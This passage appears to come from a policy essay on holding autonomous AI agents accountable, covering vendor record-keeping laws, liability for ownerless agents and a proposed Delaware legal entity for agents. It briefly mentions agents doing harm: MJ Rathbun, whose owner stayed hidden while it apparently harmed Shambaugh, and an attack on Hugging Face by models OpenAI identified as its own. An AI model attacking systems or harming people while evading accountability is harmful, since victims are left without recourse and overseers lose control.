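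Companies that sell access to models are a better place to start, because they already have paying customers. A law could require them to keep records linking an agent's activity to an account and to release them under a court order. This would not need a public register, and it would have covered MJ Rathbun when its owner used commercial models. It would not cover an owner who runs a free model at home, and Shambaugh expects those models to become more capable.

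Some proposals are about agents that have no owner. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) argues that company liability cannot reach them. The charter would let such agents incorporate, and suggests they might do so to get network access. It mentions the attack on Hugging Face as a warning, but that is a poor example of a missing owner, since OpenAI identified the models as its own. MJ Rathbun, which had an owner all along, is a better example of a hidden one.

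*Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposal in Delaware to give an agent its own legal entity inside a supervised trial. The entity could own property and be sued, so a victim would have a named defendant. If the entity had no money, though, Shambaugh would have been no better off suing it than suing an unknown owner. To address this, the charter would require an incorporated agent to hold assets or insurance before using the open network.
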